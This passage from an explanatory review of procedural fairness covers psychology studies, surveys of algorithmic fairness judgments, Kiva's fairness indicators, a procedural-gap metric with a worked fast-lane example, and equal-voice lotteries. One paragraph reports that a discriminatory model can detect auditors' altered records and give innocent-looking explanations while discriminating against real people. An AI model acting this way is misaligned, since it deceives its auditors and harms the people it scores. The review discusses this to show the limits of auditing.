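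Thibaut and Walker's theory explains why speaking early was better than speaking late, but not why speaking late was better than silence. Lind and Tyler's idea that people take a hearing as a sign of their standing in a group explains the second result. The stakes were low, though, and a hearing that cannot change anything may insult a courier who has lost his income more than it would a student with a slightly harder target.

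People can care about being heard even when they win. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) retells Lind and Tyler's account of a woman who contested a traffic ticket. The court dismissed her case, the best result she could have had, but she left angry because the judge never heard her argument.

### Fairness judgments about algorithms

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, studied whether people judge algorithms by the standards they apply to human decision-makers. They invented cases in which a computer denied someone, for instance, a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance. Each case came with one of four kinds of explanation, or none. The first kind listed how much each fact about the person had counted, and the second showed how much a fact would have to change to alter the result. The third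 described a similar past customer, and the fourth gave statistics for people of the same age, sex or income.

Nineteen people talked through the cases in a laboratory. Another 325 rated cases online, each seeing only one kind of explanation or none, and 65 more compared all four kinds. The kind of explanation mattered mainly to people who could compare several, while the type of decision mattered more to the rest. A real applicant usually sees only one explanation, so a company probably cannot make a refusal seem fair just by choosing a better format.

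Some laboratory participants objected to judging a person by other people's records at all, and one complained that there was "no sense of negotiation". But the researchers had dropped a standard question about whether people could express their views, partly because it was hard to interpret when the decision was imaginary and made by a computer. So the ratings cannot show whether having a say matters as much when an algorithm decides as it did in Thibaut and Walker's hearings.

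Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2018) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether it was fair for a model to use particular facts to predict reoffending or the result of a police stop in New York. They defined a model's process fairness as the share of people who accept every fact it uses. If 90 of 100 people accept the use of past convictions, 60 accept the use of age, and 55 accept both, a model that uses both facts scores 0.55. Dropping the facts people disliked made the predictions less accurate but did little harm to the fairness of the outcomes.

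This measure would have registered the Participation Council's objection to using applicants' year of birth. However, the respondents were not the people such models score, and a minority may have good reason to resent the use of a fact that most respondents accept. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, add that a list of a model's inputs does not show how the model uses them. They trained a model on data that included people's race and found no clear sign that it used race to favour either group.

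Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) built a tool that small groups used to divide goods among themselves. It explained the fairness rules behind the algorithm, showed how people's stated preferences had led to the allocation, and then let the group change the result. Explaining the rules did not by itself make the division seem fairer, and showing how the allocation came about raised some people's fairness ratings and lowered others'. Ratings consistently rose when people could change the result. This is some evidence that control matters with algorithms too, though people dividing goods in one room can renegotiate much more easily than a shopper can dispute a watchlist.

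### Indicators from a lender's staff

More recently, researchers have moved from asking whether one decision seemed fair to choosing what an organisation should monitor. Fu and Lyu (2025) applied the psychologists' categories to facial recognition at a university, where a lack of transparency violated users' expectations of fairness. Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, worked with nine employees of Kiva, an American non-profit through which individuals lend small sums, often $25, to borrowers around the world. Kiva's software affects who gets funded by recommending loans to lenders.

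In three workshops between December 2024 and June 2025, the employees designed search results and emails, then discussed how to tell whether these were fair. The researchers drew up fairness indicators from these discussions.

| Kind of fairness | Difficulty the staff raised | Proposed indicators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpersonal and informational | A smiling photograph helps lenders to connect with a borrower, but may put other borrowers at a disadvantage | Features of photographs; depth and quality of the information given to lenders |
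| Procedural | Kiva can promote neglected loans, but one employee compared this to "playing God" | Share of lenders who search for themselves; what users think of the recommendations |
| Distributive | A funded loan helps the borrower, but the lender may lose money | Risk to lenders against impact on borrowers; feedback on whether results seem fair |

One employee suggested rotating loans through the best positions on the site, as some farmers' markets rotate their stalls. Every loan would then get a turn, regardless of its photograph, much as a lottery gives every passenger the same chance of being searched.

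The indicators are meant to start discussions among staff, and nobody has yet shown that using them makes Kiva fairer. No borrowers or lenders took part, because the researchers had no access to lenders' details for privacy reasons and borrowers in dozens of countries would have been difficult to reach. The employees knew borrowers' and lenders' problems well, but Jaggar's warning about imagining other people's side of a discussion applies to them too. Borrowers might have wanted to know how to appeal when Kiva or one of its local partners turned them down, and none of the indicators covers that.

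### MacCoun's objection

In 2005 the psychologist Robert MacCoun called procedural fairness a double-edged sword. He worried that if people accept bad outcomes more readily when they feel heard, an authority can give them a hearing instead of a better outcome. Wang and colleagues mention the same effect as part of the case for studying procedural fairness. A supermarket, for example, could train managers to listen sympathetically to every customer it bans but give them no power to lift a ban. Its fairness ratings might rise while innocent people stayed banned.

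Defenders of the research can reply that explaining how people judge a procedure does not mean recommending that anyone exploit it. Researchers can also test perceived and actual fairness separately. The supermarket could offer hearings at randomly chosen branches and compare customers' fairness ratings with those at other branches. It could also slip files containing known mistakes into the managers' work and count how many mistakes they correct. If the ratings rise but the number of corrections does not, the hearings have mostly made the bans easier to accept. The surveys at Ben-Gurion Airport mainly provided evidence of perceived fairness.

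People's feelings still matter under this approach. A procedure that corrects every mistake but leaves people feeling humiliated has failed at something important, and only those people can report how they felt.

### Comparing the reasons behind a model's scores

Computer scientists can inspect a model without relying on anyone's impressions. In *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a model's procedure is fair when it reasons in the same way about similar people from different groups. The researchers pair each person with the most similar person from the other group. For each of them, they compute an explanation, which here means a list of numbers showing how strongly the score responds to each fact. They then measure how far apart the two lists are:

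procedural gap = (1/*k*) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |*aᵢⱼ* − *bᵢⱼ*|

Here *k* is the number of pairs, and *aᵢⱼ* and *bᵢⱼ* are the responses to fact *j* for the two members of pair *i*. For each pair, the formula adds up the differences between the two responses to each fact, ignoring minus signs. It then averages these totals over all pairs. A gap of zero means the model gives each fact the same importance for both members of every pair.

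Suppose an airport uses a model to decide which travellers may use a fast lane. For group A, the model gives travel history a weight of 3 and payment method a weight of 1. For group B, the weights are reversed. A long history or a card payment counts as +1, and a short history or a cash payment as −1. The model admits anyone whose weighted total is above zero. Each group has equal numbers of travellers with each of the four combinations of history and payment method.

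| Traveller | Score in group A | Score in group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long history, card | 4, admitted | 4, admitted |
| Long history, cash | 2, admitted | −2, refused |
| Short history, card | −2, refused | 2, admitted |
| Short history, cash | −4, refused | −4, refused |

The model admits half of each group, so comparing approval rates reveals no problem. But the procedural gap is |3 − 1| + |1 − 3| = 4 for every pair. The response to the group label is the same for both members of a pair, so it adds nothing to the gap. If the airport used weights of 3 and 1 for everybody, the gap would fall to zero and the approval rates would stay at 50 percent.

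Comparing the decisions for each pair would also expose the problem in the two middle rows, but not in the first or last. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give a similar example of two loan applicants whom a model approves for different reasons. They argue that such a model gives each group different incentives. In the fast-lane example, a refused traveller with a short travel history who pays cash could get in by changing only her travel history if she is in group A, or only her method of payment if she is in group B. She could change how she pays the next day, but building a longer travel history might take years.

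### When procedural and distributive fairness agree or conflict

Wang and colleagues added the procedural gap to the quantity that training minimises, so that the model learned to be both accurate and consistent. They then checked the trained model with a separate test introduced in their earlier paper. This test takes 100 matched pairs and uses a different kind of explanation, which estimates how much each fact contributed to a person's score. It then calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a difference between the groups' explanations at least as large as the one observed. A result near 1 suggests a fair procedure, and the researchers treat 0.05 or less as unfair.

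They tried this on one artificial dataset and six real ones, covering subjects such as income, bar exams and reoffending. The reoffending data come from the COMPAS dispute, but the models are the researchers' own.

| | Average of seven datasets, ordinary training | Average, trained for consistency | COMPAS data, ordinary training | COMPAS data, trained for consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
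| Accuracy | 84.4% | 83.5% | 68.1% | 68.3% |
| Procedural test (higher is fairer) | 0.158 | 0.917 | 0.619 | 0.982 |
| Difference between groups in rate of positive predictions | 19.1 points | 12.2 points | 23.9 points | 26.1 points |

On average, making the procedure more consistent also brought the groups' results closer together, with little loss of accuracy, but on the COMPAS data the results moved slightly further apart. The ordinary model had already passed the procedural test there, so most of the difference in results came from the data.

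The researchers then varied the data and the procedure separately. When they removed information related to group membership from the data and trained the model to be consistent, the groups' results differed by at most 5.3 points. With the original data and a consistent model, the difference was between 0.4 and 26.1 points. With data that had little or no bias and a model trained to be inconsistent, it was between 12.4 and 46.6 points. They concluded that an unfair procedure affects results more than biased data does. That conclusion depends partly on how strongly they trained the models to be unfair, so it may not hold for models trained without that aim.

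Procedural and distributive fairness tend to improve together when a model strongly favours one group, but they can conflict when the procedure is consistent and only the groups' data differ. The researchers tried three standard methods of making positive predictions equally common in both groups. All three brought the groups' results closer, but the models that had failed the researchers' test of procedural fairness still failed it, and two that had passed now failed too. The models had learned to favour the disadvantaged group to offset a difference in the data. This resembles Mulligan and colleagues' perverse rule for accepting men and women, though there was a better reason for it here.

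Whether such an offset is unfair depends on why the data differ. If police arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct, a model that gives every past arrest the same weight treats unlike records alike, and giving those arrests less weight could be a correction. If the groups really behave differently, the same adjustment is harder to defend. The procedural test cannot distinguish these situations because its measure of similarity is based on the recorded data. Wang and colleagues would prefer to clean the data first and then apply one procedure to everyone. That would avoid the conflict, but it requires knowing what the clean data should look like, and the researchers knew the right answer only for their artificial dataset.

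### What a passing result can hide

The procedural test can pass an unfair procedure or fail a fair one. In their earlier paper, Wang and colleagues found that with too few pairs it could miss a procedure they had built to be unfair. A pass may therefore mean only that the auditor looked at too few people. Too small a sample may also explain the finding of no significant racial difference in the Metropolitan Police's software.

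Poor matches cause the opposite mistake. On a German credit dataset with only 200 people available for testing, a model built to be fair scored 0.525, whereas similar models on the other datasets scored above 0.9. The paired people differed enough to justify different treatment. When the researchers searched all 1,000 records for closer matches, the score rose to 0.708. They recommend choosing pairs from at least 1,000 people. That would be easy for an airport but hard for a university investigating one student's complaint.

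An organisation that wants to pass can also cheat. Popoola and Sheppard review work showing that a discriminatory model can trick common explanation methods into giving innocent-looking reasons. Many of these methods alter records and measure how the model's score changes. A model that detects the altered records can score them fairly while discriminating against real people. They conclude that explanations produced after the fact cannot certify a fair procedure, especially when the auditor can only submit inputs and see the outputs. An auditor with access to the model's code and training data is harder to fool. Lighthouse Reports had this access when Amsterdam handed over Smart Check.

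Even honest explanations may not help everyone equally. Popoola and Sheppard define "epistemic fairness" as people's equal ability to understand an explanation and act on it, and report that no existing metric measures this. For example, a refusal letter written only in Dutch could give every applicant the same reasons, but recent migrants who don't read Dutch could not use them.

### Equal voice in a collective choice

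Caiata and colleagues define procedural fairness as an equal say in a choice that affects everyone. They study a bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly picks one of several options by weighted lottery and learns how much each person benefits. With *N* people, the lottery is procedurally fair if its total probability can be divided into *N* equal shares, one per person, with each share assigned to that person's favourite option. The favourite options of any group therefore together get at least the group's proportional share of the probability.

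Suppose two people benefit only from option 1 and a third benefits only from option 2. Equal voice gives option 1 a two-thirds chance and option 2 a one-third chance. A system designed to benefit everyone equally would give each option a one-half chance, and one designed to maximize total benefit would always pick option 1. The lottery with equal chances scores 5/6 for equal voice, because the two supporters of option 1 should get two-thirds of the probability but get only half.

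The researchers compared several aims in 7,776 artificial cases. Lotteries designed for equal voice achieved an average of 97 percent of the maximum total benefit. Maximising total benefit gave an average voice score of only 0.78, and aiming for equal benefits gave 0.67. In an example with the real preferences of 50 voters, equal voice achieved 90 percent of the maximum benefit, while maximising benefit reduced the voice score to 0.38.

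Equal voice can greatly reduce a person's benefit in particular cases. In one of the paper's examples, the first person gets a benefit of 1 from option 1 and 0.99 from option 2, while the second gets 0 from option 1 and 1 from option 2. Always choosing option 2 would leave the first person only 0.01 below their best outcome. Equal voice requires a coin toss, which raises the first person's average benefit from 0.99 to 0.995 and halves the second person's. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses for the sake of equal influence. But the first person might willingly accept option 2 if asked, and the paper's definition does not count a willing compromise as equal representation.

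Caiata and colleagues also measure what Thibaut and Walker call control over the decision, whereas the courtroom experiments varied control over the process. The traffic-court story is about control over the process too. The woman was angry because the judge never heard her argument, and a share in a lottery would not have helped with that.

Equal voice could still be useful where people must share one arrangement, such as when the residents of a street decide whether to have a permanent camera. Someone would first have to decide who counts as a participant. If only residents count, the lottery would still get a perfect score even though the people who walk through every day to work have no voice.

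### Leventhal's rules as a checklist

The two software measures cover different parts of Leventhal's six rules for a fair procedure, and neither covers most of them.

| Leventhal's rule | Comparing a model's explanations | Equal voice in a collective choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Covered across groups, for people with similar records | Each person's influence is equal, but how the chosen option treats people is not covered |
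| Freedom from bias | Partly covered, but biased records can pass | Partly covered, since nobody's preference counts for more |
| Accurate information | Not covered | Not covered |
| Correction of mistakes | Not covered | Not covered |
| Representation of those affected | Not covered | Covered as a share of control, without a hearing |
| Ethical standards | Not covered | Not covered |

A model that stopped every traveller with an odd passport number would be useless, but it would do very well in a comparison of explanations because it would treat similar people from every group alike. Grgić-Hlača's survey comes closer to measuring the rule about ethical standards, since people can object to the use of a fact on moral grounds. Courtesy is missing from the table because Leventhal did not list it separately. Courtesy depends on what staff do after the software has produced its answer, so an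 auditor has to watch them or ask the people they dealt with.

Neither method measures correction, but an auditor could do so by submitting complaints known to be justified and recording how many the organisation upholds, how long it takes, and whether it tells the person. Airports test their screening in a similar way, by sending testers through with hidden items. A comparison of the explanations behind Uber's face checks would not have shown Uber's delay in restoring Pa Edrissa Manjang's account or its failure to tell him.
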